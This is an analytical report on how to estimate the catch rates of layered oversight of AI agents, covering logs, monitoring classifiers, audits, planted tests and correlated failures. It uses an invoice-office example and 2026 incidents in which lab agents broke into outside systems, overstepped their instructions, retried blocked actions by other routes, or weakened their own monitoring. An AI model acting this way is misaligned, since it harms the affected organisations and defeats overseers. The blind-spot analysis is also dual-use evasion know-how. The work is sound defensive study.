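Logging's 95% is also a guess, and a log can be incomplete in ways that counting its entries would not reveal. In one run in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, an agent tried to purge a calendar with every credential it had, including an administrator's token from a backup file. A gate refused the attempt seven times. The gate's log recorded this, but the log of the simulated service behind the gate did not. Similarly, an invoice office that kept only the bank's records would not know about attempts its own gateway had blocked.

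An entry can also contain too little information. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, used simple rules to select actions for an AI auditor to examine. The rules missed two browser clicks because the records identified each button by a number, not by its label. When the auditor examined every action in context, it flagged both runs. A record can therefore have too little detail for a simple monitor but enough for a careful auditor. The model leaves out this difference because it assumes that a recorded act is equally visible to every reader.

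### Monitoring

The best evidence on monitoring comes from Claude Code's auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those the user has not authorized. The classifier counts as a prevention layer in the model because it blocks actions. But a monitor must also tell forbidden actions from permitted ones, so the classifier's error rates are a reasonable substitute for a monitor's.

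Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for three sets of actions. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, and these blocks all count as false alarms. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the organization, and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Because that last sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% is wide, from about 9% to 30%.

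Because misbehavior is rare, even a false-alarm rate this low can make most alerts false. If ten in 10,000 actions were forbidden, the classifier would catch about eight of them and also stop about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six alerts would be false.

Developers can reduce missed cases by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. The classifier's quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the real cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. A supplier that quotes only a catch rate leaves out how many harmless actions its classifier blocked to achieve it.

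An independent test produced a far worse result. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk of the task was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those it should have blocked. More than a third of the 253 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. The classifier reviewed the other 160, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones.

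Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 17% and 81% to the different workload and see no contradiction with Anthropic's figure. They are probably right, which means that a monitor's catch rate depends on its workload. The assumed 80% is close to what Anthropic measured on real cases, but it would be too high for an office whose instructions are often vague. If an agent told to "clear the outstanding invoices" includes the disputed ones, a monitor could have trouble judging whether that was reasonable.

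OpenAI's 90.3% has a similar limitation. Real internal traffic contained too few dangerous cases, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic ones. Their reviewer also examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so it would miss anything harmful the agent did inside it.

### Audit

The operator decides how many records the auditor reads, so only the assumed 70% recognition rate needs evidence.

Zhang and colleagues tested an AI auditor on 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe. When it examined every action, it flagged 81.5% of the unsafe runs and 11.8% of the safe ones. When rules selected which actions it examined, it flagged 72.8% of the unsafe runs and 5.9% of the safe ones, and the average number of checks per run fell from 8.15 to 2.33.

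These rates depend on how Zhang and colleagues scored the runs. They flagged a run after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones. Without the second criterion, the full audit would have caught only 61.7%. The AI model's provider refused to process some traces, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. If they had ignored refusals, the cheaper audit's 72.8% could have been as low as 55.6%. They also kept only runs on which the benchmark's two labels agreed, which probably removed some of the runs that were hardest to judge.

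The assumed 70% is therefore within the range for an AI auditor, but people may find the work harder. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026), agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong answer. An automatic detector labeled whether each agent had checked the calculator's result, and a human reviewer agreed with the label on 67 of 81 traces (83%).

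That agreement is weak evidence that the detector is accurate, because the reviewer saw no checking in 75 of the 81 traces, and a detector that always answered "no" would have agreed 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.29. The reviewer could also see the automatic labels, which favored agreement. Two annotators who could not see the labels then judged 40 randomly chosen traces, and the kappa between them was also 0.29.

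The annotators and the detector agreed every time on whether the final answer was correct. An auditor can judge about as easily whether the invoice agent released money. But two competent auditors could well disagree about whether the agent went beyond what the official meant, which is more like the question of whether it checked the calculator.

At the assumed reading rate of 10%, this uncertainty hardly changes the risk. If the auditor recognized between 56% and 82% of the misbehavior in the records it read, the audit would catch between 5.6% and 8.2% of all misbehavior in the records, and the risk would stay between 0.045 and 0.046. If the auditor read every record, the risk would range from 0.017 to 0.027.

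### What fraud controls can and cannot show

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of fraud by people against their own employers. For each of 18 controls, it compares the median loss and the median time before detection in organizations that had the control with those in organizations that lacked it.

| Control | Median loss with control | Without | Median duration with control | Without |
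|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Internal audit department | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
| Employee support programs | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 months | 12 months |

ACFE says only that the controls, including surprise audits, are associated with lower fraud losses. There are good reasons not to conclude from this that surprise audits halve those losses.

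Organizations that have one control tend to have others. Of the victim organizations with at least 100 employees, 52% had surprise audits and 58% had data monitoring, compared with 16% and 17% of the smaller ones. A comparison of organizations with and without surprise audits therefore also reflects differences in their size and number of other controls.

The last row of the table suggests how much such differences matter. Employee support programs, such as counseling, don't detect fraud, and the table shows no difference in how long fraud lasted at organizations that had them. Yet the median loss at these organizations was 36% lower, a slightly larger reduction than the 33% associated with an internal audit department. Support may remove someone's motive to steal, but organizations with such programs probably also differ in other ways.

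The comparison also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered. Suppose two companies each suffer one fraud of $200,000 and two of $20,000. One monitors its data and finds all three, so its median loss is $20,000. The other doesn't monitor its data and finds only the large one, so its median is $200,000. Monitoring appears to have cut losses by 90%, although both companies lost the same amount.

### The missing denominator

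A layer's catch rate is the number of acts it caught divided by the number that reached it. Incident records give the first number but not the second, because they omit acts that nobody noticed. For example, ACFE found that tips uncovered 43% of detected frauds, so tips must uncover a smaller share of all frauds.

The teaching values show how large the error can be. Of 200 completed acts, monitoring reports 152 and audit finds about three more. The office's incident register therefore contains about 155 acts, and monitoring found 98% of them. But monitoring caught only 80% of the logged acts and 76% of all completed acts. If the office stopped auditing, monitoring would account for 100% of the register while still catching the same 152 acts.

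Anthropic's 52 real cases have the same problem, because they come from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. If the actions that everyone missed are also harder for the classifier to recognize, its true miss rate is above 17%. Collecting more incidents in the same way would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the bias.

### Planted tests

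When the total number of forbidden acts is unknown, an operator can stage a known number and count how many each layer catches. Anthropic did this with its dangerous prompts, and Adeniji and colleagues did it with their faulty calculator.

An employee at the invoice office could use the agent's account to stage 50 forbidden acts with the prevention layers switched off. The office would first count how many appear in the log, then how many of those produce an alert that a person sees. It could also mix the same records into the auditor's normal reading without identifying them. The sandbox needs a separate trial, using acts that the permission limits would allow, because its catch rate covers only the acts that reach it.

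Suppose all 50 acts appear in the log and the monitor reports 40. Its estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. The whole interval is above the roughly 60% at which losing the sandbox becomes worse than losing the monitor. If the monitor reported 8 of 10 acts, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would be 49% to 94%, too wide to show which loss is worse.

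*SoK* (2026), a study of how laboratories evaluate security products, identifies three requirements for such tests. The evaluator must be able to cause the failure, the product must refuse the act for the right reason, and there must be evidence of the refusal. Under the second requirement, the sandbox does not pass if the invoice agent's login to the bank fails because the stolen password has expired.

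Choosing realistic test cases is harder. Auto mode missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data out, 11% of the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers and 81% of the dangerous actions on ambiguous tasks. The classifier version may have differed between tests, but the choice of cases probably explains most of this range. An office that tests its monitor only on obvious thefts will therefore overestimate how much misbehavior it catches.

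Developers may also tune a monitor to the cases they have seen, and keeping some tests secret helps with this. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier, then retest it with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. After improvements to the classifier, the miss rate across the shared and secret sets fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

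### Capture-recapture

Another method uses real misbehavior and estimates the number of unnoticed acts from the overlap between two detection layers. Ecologists count fish the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose monitoring finds 40 cases and audit finds 10, with 8 cases in both. (These counts are separate from the teaching values.) The audit's ten cases serve as a test of the monitor, which also found eight of them, so its estimated catch rate is 80%. If its 40 cases are 80% of the total, the total is 50:

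40 × 10 / 8 = 50

Together the two layers found 42 different cases, and an estimated eight more went unnoticed, for a total of 50. This total is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. It would be 57 if the layers had seven cases in common and 44 if they had nine.

The calculation assumes that a case the monitor finds is no more likely than any other to turn up in the audit. This assumption fails when some cases are easier for both layers to find. In a set of 200 acts, half easy to recognize and half hard, monitoring might find 90 easy acts and 10 hard ones, and audit might find 40 easy and 10 hard. If the layers work independently within each group, 36 easy acts and one hard act will be found by both. The estimated total is then 100 × 50 / 37, or about 135, far below the true 200.

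The estimate is too low because 40 of the 50 acts the audit found were easy ones. The monitor had caught 37 of those 50, or 74%, which overstates its true catch rate of 50% over all 200 acts.

In Anthropic's experiment, the testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, so an estimate of the total can be checked against the true number. Both stopped 137 of the commands, the testers alone stopped 6, the classifier alone stopped 800, and 110 got past both. Someone who knew only about the 943 stopped commands, and which of the two had stopped each one, would estimate the total at 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978. That is only 7% too low, but it would put the number of unnoticed commands at 35 instead of 110.

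This happened because the overlap was slightly too large. An overlap of about 127 commands, ten fewer than the actual number, would have given the right total. The testers stopped 15% of the commands the classifier stopped, but only 5% of those it missed. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but the testers and the classifier probably rated some of the same commands as more dangerous.

If auditors skip records that have already produced an alert, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. Choosing records because of an alert has the opposite effect. The method therefore needs auditors who choose records at random and don't know what the monitor reported.

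Even if applied perfectly, the estimate would miss acts that left no record. With the teaching values, audit would find about 13 of the 190 recorded acts if all of them were subject to random sampling, and monitoring would have reported about 11 of those 13. The estimated total would be 190, which omits the ten unrecorded acts because neither layer could find them. The office would need planted tests of the log to learn about those ten.

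### Whether invented rates make the model worthless

A skeptic can object that multiplying the five rates gives a meaningless number, because three of them are guesses and the other two vary with the test. Writing the result to three decimal places, as 0.045, also suggests more precision than the rates support.

This is correct as a criticism of the baseline risk. The table keeps the other teaching values and replaces only the monitor's catch rate, using the results for auto mode.

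| Monitor's catch rate | Source of the rate | Risk | Risk achievement worth: logging | Monitoring | Human audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | Synthetic attempts to send data out | 0.020 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 1.04 |
| 83% | Real overstepping | 0.040 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 1.06 |
| 80% | Teaching value | 0.045 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1.06 |
| 19% | Ambiguous tasks | 0.153 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.07 |

The highest risk is more than seven times the lowest, and changing the other rates would widen the range. The figure of one undetected attempt in 22 is therefore too uncertain to give a minister as a forecast.

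The rankings change less. Logging is just above monitoring in every row, and audit is last. The sandbox and the permission limits stay at 2.5 and 2.0 throughout, so they move from third and fourth place to first and second when the monitor catches only 19%.

Some of the guesses also don't affect parts of the ranking. Missing logging would multiply the risk by 4.4 even if the guess for the permission limits were 10% or 90% instead of 50%. If the log recorded anywhere from 80% to 99% of completed acts, instead of the guessed 95%, missing logging would multiply the risk by 2.9 to 5.2, still more than the 2.5 for a missing sandbox. A measurement within that range would improve the estimate of risk without changing which of the two layers matters more.

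However, varying the rates cannot reveal an error in the formula. If the layers tend to miss the same acts, as the testers and the classifier did to some extent, every row of the table could be wrong in the same direction.

The ranges show which measurements could change a decision. An office that can run only one or two rounds of planted tests should start with the monitor and the sandbox, because their catch rates largely determine whether the sandbox or the log matters more.

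## Late detection and repeated misbehavior

The model so far leaves out delay and treats each attempt separately, although an agent that meets an obstacle often tries again. Accounting for delay and repeated attempts makes some layers, especially audit, look weaker than their catch rates suggest.

### How long an act stays unnoticed

Suppose the invoice agent emails a supplier a list of upcoming payments once a quarter without authorization. The log records each email, but the monitor doesn't flag it. The auditor samples each quarter's records and, at the assumed catch rate, has a 7% chance of finding that quarter's email. On average, the auditor needs 1/0.07, or about 14, audits to find one, which takes roughly three and a half years.

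The time to detection varies widely around the average. The chance that the emails are still unnoticed is 75% after one year, 36% after three and a half years and 23% after five.

These figures depend on how many records the misbehavior leaves. If the agent sent the email every week, each quarter's log would contain 13 of them, and the audit would have a 61% chance of finding at least one. The average time to notice would drop to about five months. A sampling audit is much better at finding frequent misbehavior than rare, even if the rare kind does more damage.

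The calculation also gives the auditor a fresh chance every quarter, which may be too generous. Sicherman, in *Evaluating Late Detection Capability Against Diverse Insider Adversaries*, dealt with this problem at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the late 1980s. He wanted to know how soon a nuclear site would notice that an employee had taken material, given its daily checks, monthly inventories and yearly audits. For each kind of check, experts at the site estimate the chance that the first one reveals the loss, and the chance that the next one does if the first did not. When the two chances are equal, the probability of notice after *k* checks with catch rate *c* is

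1 − (1 − *c*)ᵏ

which is the formula behind the quarterly audit example.

The chances of detection on the first and later checks often differ, because whatever made the first check miss the problem may make the next one miss it too. In one of Sicherman's illustrations, a check has a 50% chance of revealing the loss the first time and only 10% the second time. If the chance stayed at 10% from then on, 60 daily checks would almost certainly reveal the loss. People who worked at nuclear sites found that too optimistic. If the chance fell to zero after the second check, the probability of detection would never exceed 55%. Sicherman chose a curve between these extremes, in which the chance keeps falling (to 7%, then 5%) and the probability of detection reaches about 80% after 60 days.

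The same doubt applies to the auditor's 70% recognition rate. The auditor may miss the other 30% by chance in any given quarter, or because it consists of kinds of misbehavior that this auditor never recognizes. In the second case, the chance that the emails are still unnoticed after 14 audits is 46% instead of 36%. After ten years it is 31% instead of 5%, and further audits by the same person barely reduce it. To improve a site's checks, Sicherman suggests, among other things, rotating the people who take the inventory. For the invoice office, a new auditor every year or two might help more than extra hours for the current one.

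### Whether notice comes in time

An official who learns of a forbidden payment after the bank has paid it can investigate, but may not get the money back. Physical security, the subject of Garcia's *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, has a rule for such cases. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of training slides from the US Sandia National Laboratories, calls it the principle of timely detection. Guards can interrupt a thief only if their response takes less time than the thief still needs after the first detection. The critical detection point is the last point on the thief's route where this holds. An alarm beyond it is a late detection, because the guards will arrive after the thief has finished.

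Suppose a forbidden payment order goes through at 10 a.m., the bank will pay it at 5 p.m., and the office needs two hours to get it canceled. The critical detection point is 3 p.m., the latest time at which an official can read the monitor's alert and still stop the payment. The next quarterly audit will come too late to stop it, however good the auditor is.

Assume the monitor still reports 80% of recorded acts, but officials read only half of its alerts by the 3 p.m. deadline. The monitor then catches 40% of recorded acts in time, and audit catches none. Of 1,000 attempts, 124 are completed without anyone noticing by the deadline, compared with 45 that nobody ever notices.

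The office could hire someone to read alerts sooner, or it could delay the payments. Lohn (2025) points out in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a mathematical study of layered computer defenses, that defenders can slow a process, for instance by throttling transfers or requiring human approval before risky actions. If the bank held every payment for a day and officials read all the alerts within that day, the 124 would fall to 48 with the same monitor.

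Defenses that only delay an intruder work better against a slow one than a fast one. In one of Lohn's models, each defense only delays the attacker, and the defender may discover the attacker during the delay. The chance of getting past all *n* defenses undiscovered is e^(−λτn), where λ is the rate of discovery and τ is the time each defense takes to overcome. With five defenses that take an hour each and a discovery rate of one per hour, the chance is 0.7%. If an agent needed only six minutes for each defense, the chance would be 61%. If staff read alerts at human speed, defenses that would stop a human intruder could therefore fail to stop a software agent.

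Some harm leaves almost no time for a response. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which one of the company's models put a harmful software package on a public registry. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 outside systems.

Late detection is still useful. Sicherman lists faster recovery of the material, a better chance of finding out what caused an alarm, protection against hoax threats, and more confidence that nothing is missing when no alarm has gone off. In the invoice example, detection in the second year prevents further emails, although those already sent can't be recalled. Sicherman's model gives only the probability of detection by a certain date, so the people responsible have to judge how much earlier detection is worth, for example how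 much better two days would be than three.

### Repeated attempts

At a risk of 0.045, an unnoticed completed act is unlikely on any single attempt. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.045)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90

and the expected number is a little over two. The chance reaches about half after only 15 attempts. To keep it down to 10% over 50 attempts, the office would need a risk of about 0.002 per attempt, less than a twentieth of the present figure.

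Lohn gives the general formula for *N* attempts against *n* defenses, each of which fails with probability *p*:

1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ

The term *p*ⁿ is the chance that every defense fails on the same attempt. In the agent model, the risk of 0.045 replaces this term because the shared log means the failure probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Lohn concludes from the formula that a few more defenses can make up for an enormous increase in attempts. Ten defenses that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach at about one in 1,000 over five attempts. Each additional defense of that quality allows about 2.3 times as many attempts at the same overall risk.

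That result requires the defenses to fail independently of one another, which the next section examines. It also requires the attempts to be independent, and Lohn notes that those in traditional automated attacks are not. If an attacker repeats one technique, a defense that holds once will usually hold every time. Suppose the invoice agent makes 50 identical attempts and every layer responds to each in the same way. The chance of at least one unnoticed completed act is then only 4.5%, but if it happens, all 50 attempts end that way. An agent that varies its approach is more likely to complete at least one act unnoticed, but the average number of unnoticed acts is the same.

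An agent may also learn from each failure. Lohn considers an attacker who tries each defense until it breaks and stays broken. Such an agent would always get through the office's two prevention layers eventually, after an average of two and a half blocked attempts. The office's protection would then depend on noticing those attempts. If every block produced a report that someone read, the agent would complete the act without any warning only 20% of the time, when neither layer blocked it. That would rise to 38% if half of the blocks produced such reports, and to 100% if none did.

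Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, similarly argues in The Indian Express that a monitoring system should treat it as a warning sign when an agent is denied an action and then tries another route to the same goal.

### Repeated misses

Repetition gives the staff more chances as well. Of 50 independent attempts, about ten succeed, and the chance that the staff notice none of them is well below 1%. The office should therefore expect to catch its agent at some point and to have missed other misbehavior by then, so a first report is a good reason to search the older records.

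How much repetition helps the staff detect misbehavior depends on why they miss it. The detection layers miss 22.7% of completed acts. If each miss is independent, the chance that three acts all go unnoticed is 0.227³, or about 1%. If the layers always miss some kinds of act and always catch the others, the chance that three acts of the same kind all go unnoticed is about 23%, the same as for one act.

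The real case is probably between these two. Suppose the 5% of completed acts that leave no record all go through one channel where nobody set up logging, and the other misses are independent. The table compares the three cases.

| Number of completed acts | All misses independent | Only the unlogged channel is a blind spot | All misses are in a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
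| 3 | 1% | 6% | 23% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 5% | 23% |

With one act, the three offices are equally likely to miss it. With ten, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is almost entirely the chance that the agent has found a blind spot. More repetitions cannot bring it below that level, so an office worried about long-running misbehavior should look for blind spots before trying to slightly improve a fairly good monitor. Planted tests help only if they cover different kinds of acts, because fifty copies of one test would reveal a blind spot only for that act.

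### Four incidents from 2026

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during internal training or tests. The dates in four cases give a rough idea of how long such acts can go unnoticed, and show why the date an incident became public is a poor substitute for the date it was detected.

| Incident | Date of the acts | First to notice | Date of notice | Public disclosure |
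|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | July 11–13 | Hugging Face | By July 16 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | OpenAI | By August 12 | September 24, by the prime minister |
| Anthropic models and three organizations | From April | Anthropic | July 23–24 | July 30 |
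| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | Probably Irregular, a testing company | By late July | September 18 |

The Medicare case has the clearest gap between notice and disclosure. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent entered the portal early on June 19 Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the entry by August 12, about 55 days later. The company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on September 10. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the entry to that email, so its 84 days include 29 in which OpenAI already knew. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public two weeks after the email. Of the 98 days between the entry and the public announcement, 43 reflect slow communication rather than slow detection.

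The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The notice came far too late to prevent the access, but it let the agency close the hole. The agency could have done so a month earlier if OpenAI had written in August. OpenAI conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better.

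Google's case might never have become public. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Irregular informed Google at the end of July, and that Google saw no need to disclose the incidents because the model had stopped itself. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google confirmed them on September 18, and ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) credits The Wall Street Journal with the first report. According to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), Google had until then been one of the few AI laboratories with no disclosed security lapse. Comparing the laboratories by their disclosures in August would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about Google.

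### Warnings without a response

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within five days, before OpenAI did. OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's security team and its agents with detecting and stopping the activity on their systems in its July 21 announcement. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, and its staff connected it with Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked for stolen credentials to be revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

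OpenAI had received earlier warnings, though. According to its technical report on the incident, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission around May 26. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the same kind of test that later led to the intrusion. The on-call staff said the test did not have to stop. After another alert on July 5, the company took the compromised software offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It restarted the tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

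In the model's terms, the detection layers caught these earlier acts, because each reached a person's attention. The June alert also met the principle of timely detection, since it came two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, but no response followed. Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010) lists response, along with detection and delay, as a function that must always be present, and the agent model has no layer for it. An operator whose monitor catches 80% of recorded acts can still suffer nearly all of the harm if its staff regard the alerts as normal.

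OpenAI hired two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, but asked them to cover only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in May, June and early July came before that period, so the main source for them is OpenAI's own report. The independent review therefore does not establish why staff let the tests continue.

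### Records that nobody had read

Like most of the unnoticed acts in the model, Anthropic's incidents were on record, in transcripts that dated back to April. Anthropic began searching the transcripts on July 23 and by the next day had found all three incidents, in six of 141,006 test runs. The acts had stayed unnoticed for about three months because no one had looked for them, and recognizing them was evidently not the main difficulty. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

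The affected organizations were no better at detecting the intrusions. Anthropic could reach two of the three organizations in its case, and neither had noticed anything. Services Australia learned of the intrusion into its systems from an email OpenAI sent. Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have discovered the intrusion itself, and it is a technology company with a security team. A later section covers public institutions where intrusions lasted much longer.

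Hugging Face's discovery also led to the other three cases being noticed. Anthropic began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI found the Medicare access while reviewing older training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on July 27. ETV Bharat reports that Irregular alerted all the affected laboratories in late July, so Google's case probably came to light as a result.

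The four rows are therefore closer to one detection than to four. In the last three cases, the time to notice depended mostly on when the reviews began. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion in July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular might still not have noticed the other evidence in their files by September.

### Incidents missing from the table

A table of discovered incidents omits the unnoticed ones and makes detection look faster than it is, because the acts that take longest to notice are the least likely to be in it yet. Suppose 100 offices each have an agent that starts sending the quarterly email on the same day. After one year, audits at the assumed 7% will have exposed about 25 of them. An observer who knew only about those 25 would think that audits take an average of seven months to find this kind of misbehavior, when the true average is three and a half years.

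The 2026 incidents may be distorted in the same way. All of them took place between April and July and had been noticed by mid-August, so none could have gone undetected for much more than four months. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has told over 100 organizations about possible unauthorized activity by its agents and is still reviewing 50 petabytes of data, which costs more than $500,000 a day. That review may add older and slower cases. Arora expects current monitors to be especially likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to set off an alarm.

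The cases are also only partly comparable to a government office. In the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents, the companies were testing how well their models could attack computer systems and had deliberately switched off some of the safeguards that customers get. Both companies say those safeguards would have blocked or detected the behavior, which is plausible, but neither incident tested it. An invoice agent would have no instructions to break into anything, which should make such acts rarer. But few offices could search 141,006 transcripts in two days, and an office that never reviews its old records would have no date of notice to enter in the table.

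## When layers fail together

The risk of 0.045 comes from multiplying the layers' miss rates, which assumes that the layers fail independently. If they tend to miss the same acts, the risk is higher than 0.045. Removing a layer then raises the risk by a smaller factor than in the earlier removal table, because that layer would have missed many of the acts that the others miss.

### Independence and correlation

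Two layers fail independently if one missing an act does not change the chance that the other misses it. The probability that both miss is then the product of their miss rates. In the invoice office, the permission limits miss 50% of attempts and the sandbox misses 40%, so 20% get past both.

The model defines the sandbox's 40% as covering only attempts that have passed the permission limits. Under that definition, the multiplication is exact even if the layers aren't independent. If the office instead tested each layer alone on the same set of attempts, multiplying the rates is correct only if the layers are independent. Suppliers normally measure catch rates by testing their product alone, since they don't know which other layers a customer has.

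Correlation measures how far two layers depart from independence. It is zero if they are independent, positive if they tend to miss the same acts, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. If the two miss rates are *u* and *v* and the correlation is φ, the probability that both layers miss is

*uv* + φ√(*u*(1 − *u*)*v*(1 − *v*))

If failures of the permission limits and the sandbox had a correlation of 0.5, about 322 of 1,000 attempts would get past both, instead of 200 if the failures were independent. If the detection layers still missed 22.7% of those acts, the risk of an attempt getting past both layers undetected would be 0.073.

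A common-cause failure occurs when two or more layers fail for the same reason. Common causes make the layers' misses correlated, but misses can be correlated for other reasons too.

### Why layers miss the same acts

Layers may share a component. If the invoice office's monitor and the auditor's reading software use the same AI model, an act that this model misjudges will probably get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives this as one reason why multiplying the miss rates of several filters can give the wrong overall miss rate.

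Buying the monitor from a different supplier removes only part of the overlap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI systems may share, including their training data, their base model and the tools around them. Changing supplier may leave the training data much the same, because different companies train their models on overlapping public text.

Some acts are hard for every layer to detect, even if the layers share no component. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of Telugu, an Indian language, typed in Latin letters. If a system's input filter can't parse it, the output filter can't either. An auditor who doesn't read Telugu would have the same difficulty.

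Anthropic's paid testers and its classifier, which tended to let the same dangerous commands through, may be a mild case of this.

A layer may also rely on another one. The model already includes one case, since monitoring and audit both depend on the log, but others are easier to overlook. Ghanem points out that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. An auditor who can see that the monitor raised no alert may therefore read the record less carefully. The monitored system may even maintain the layer that monitors it. For example, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

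These problems need different fixes. A second AI model can help if the first has a flaw, but not if an act is hard for every AI model to detect. For those acts, the office needs a layer that works by another method, such as a fixed rule against payments to new accounts. If the auditor relies on the monitor's verdicts, the office can hide the verdicts until the auditor has finished.

### Program versions and hard cases

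Software engineers studied joint failure in the 1980s because of a method called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the correct ones outvote a faulty one. This works only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. Ghanem reports that the 27 programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

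Eckhardt and Lee had explained a year earlier how this could happen. In their model, each input has its own difficulty, the probability that a program fails on it. Programs that share no code still tend to fail together on the difficult inputs. Ghanem applies the model to a system that produces flaws and another that checks for them. The probability that the first produces a flaw and the second misses it is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the two tend to fail on the same inputs.

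Suppose two layers each miss 20% of acts, and half of all acts are plain thefts and half are slightly inflated payments to real suppliers.

| Pattern of misses | First layer: thefts, inflated payments | Second layer: thefts, inflated payments | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All acts equally hard | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 4% |
| Inflated payments harder for both | 5%, 35% | 5%, 35% | 6.25% |
| Each layer weak on a different kind | 5%, 35% | 35%, 5% | 1.75% |

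The average miss rates are the same in every row, so tests that reported only averages would not distinguish the three offices. The last row illustrates a result that Littlewood and Miller published in 1989. If developers deliberately use different methods, their versions can in principle fail together less often than if their failures were independent, because each version does well on the cases that are hard for the other. An office gets this benefit only if it chooses layers with different weaknesses. If it buys the two monitors with the best average scores, it may well end up in the middle row.

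### The beta factor

Reliability engineers describe shared causes of failure with a single number, the beta factor, which is the fraction of a layer's failures that come from a cause it shares with other layers. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) traces the beta factor to a 1975 paper by Karl Fleming.

Suppose an office uses several monitors that each miss 20% of acts, with a beta factor of 0.1. A shared cause then accounts for a tenth of each monitor's misses, so all the monitors miss the same 2% of acts. Two monitors together miss about 5.3% of acts, compared with 4% if they were independent. Five miss 2.0%, compared with 0.03%. Adding more monitors cannot bring the rate below 2%, so even a small beta factor accounts for almost all of the misses with five monitors, though it has little effect with two.

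Ghanem and Al-Bander report that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety electronics, puts beta factors at roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable devices of different design. The beta factor may be much higher for AI models. Ghanem and Al-Bander derive a value of about 0.46 from a study in which the verdicts of nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent votes. Those judges rated generated text, so the figure may not apply to audits of agents.

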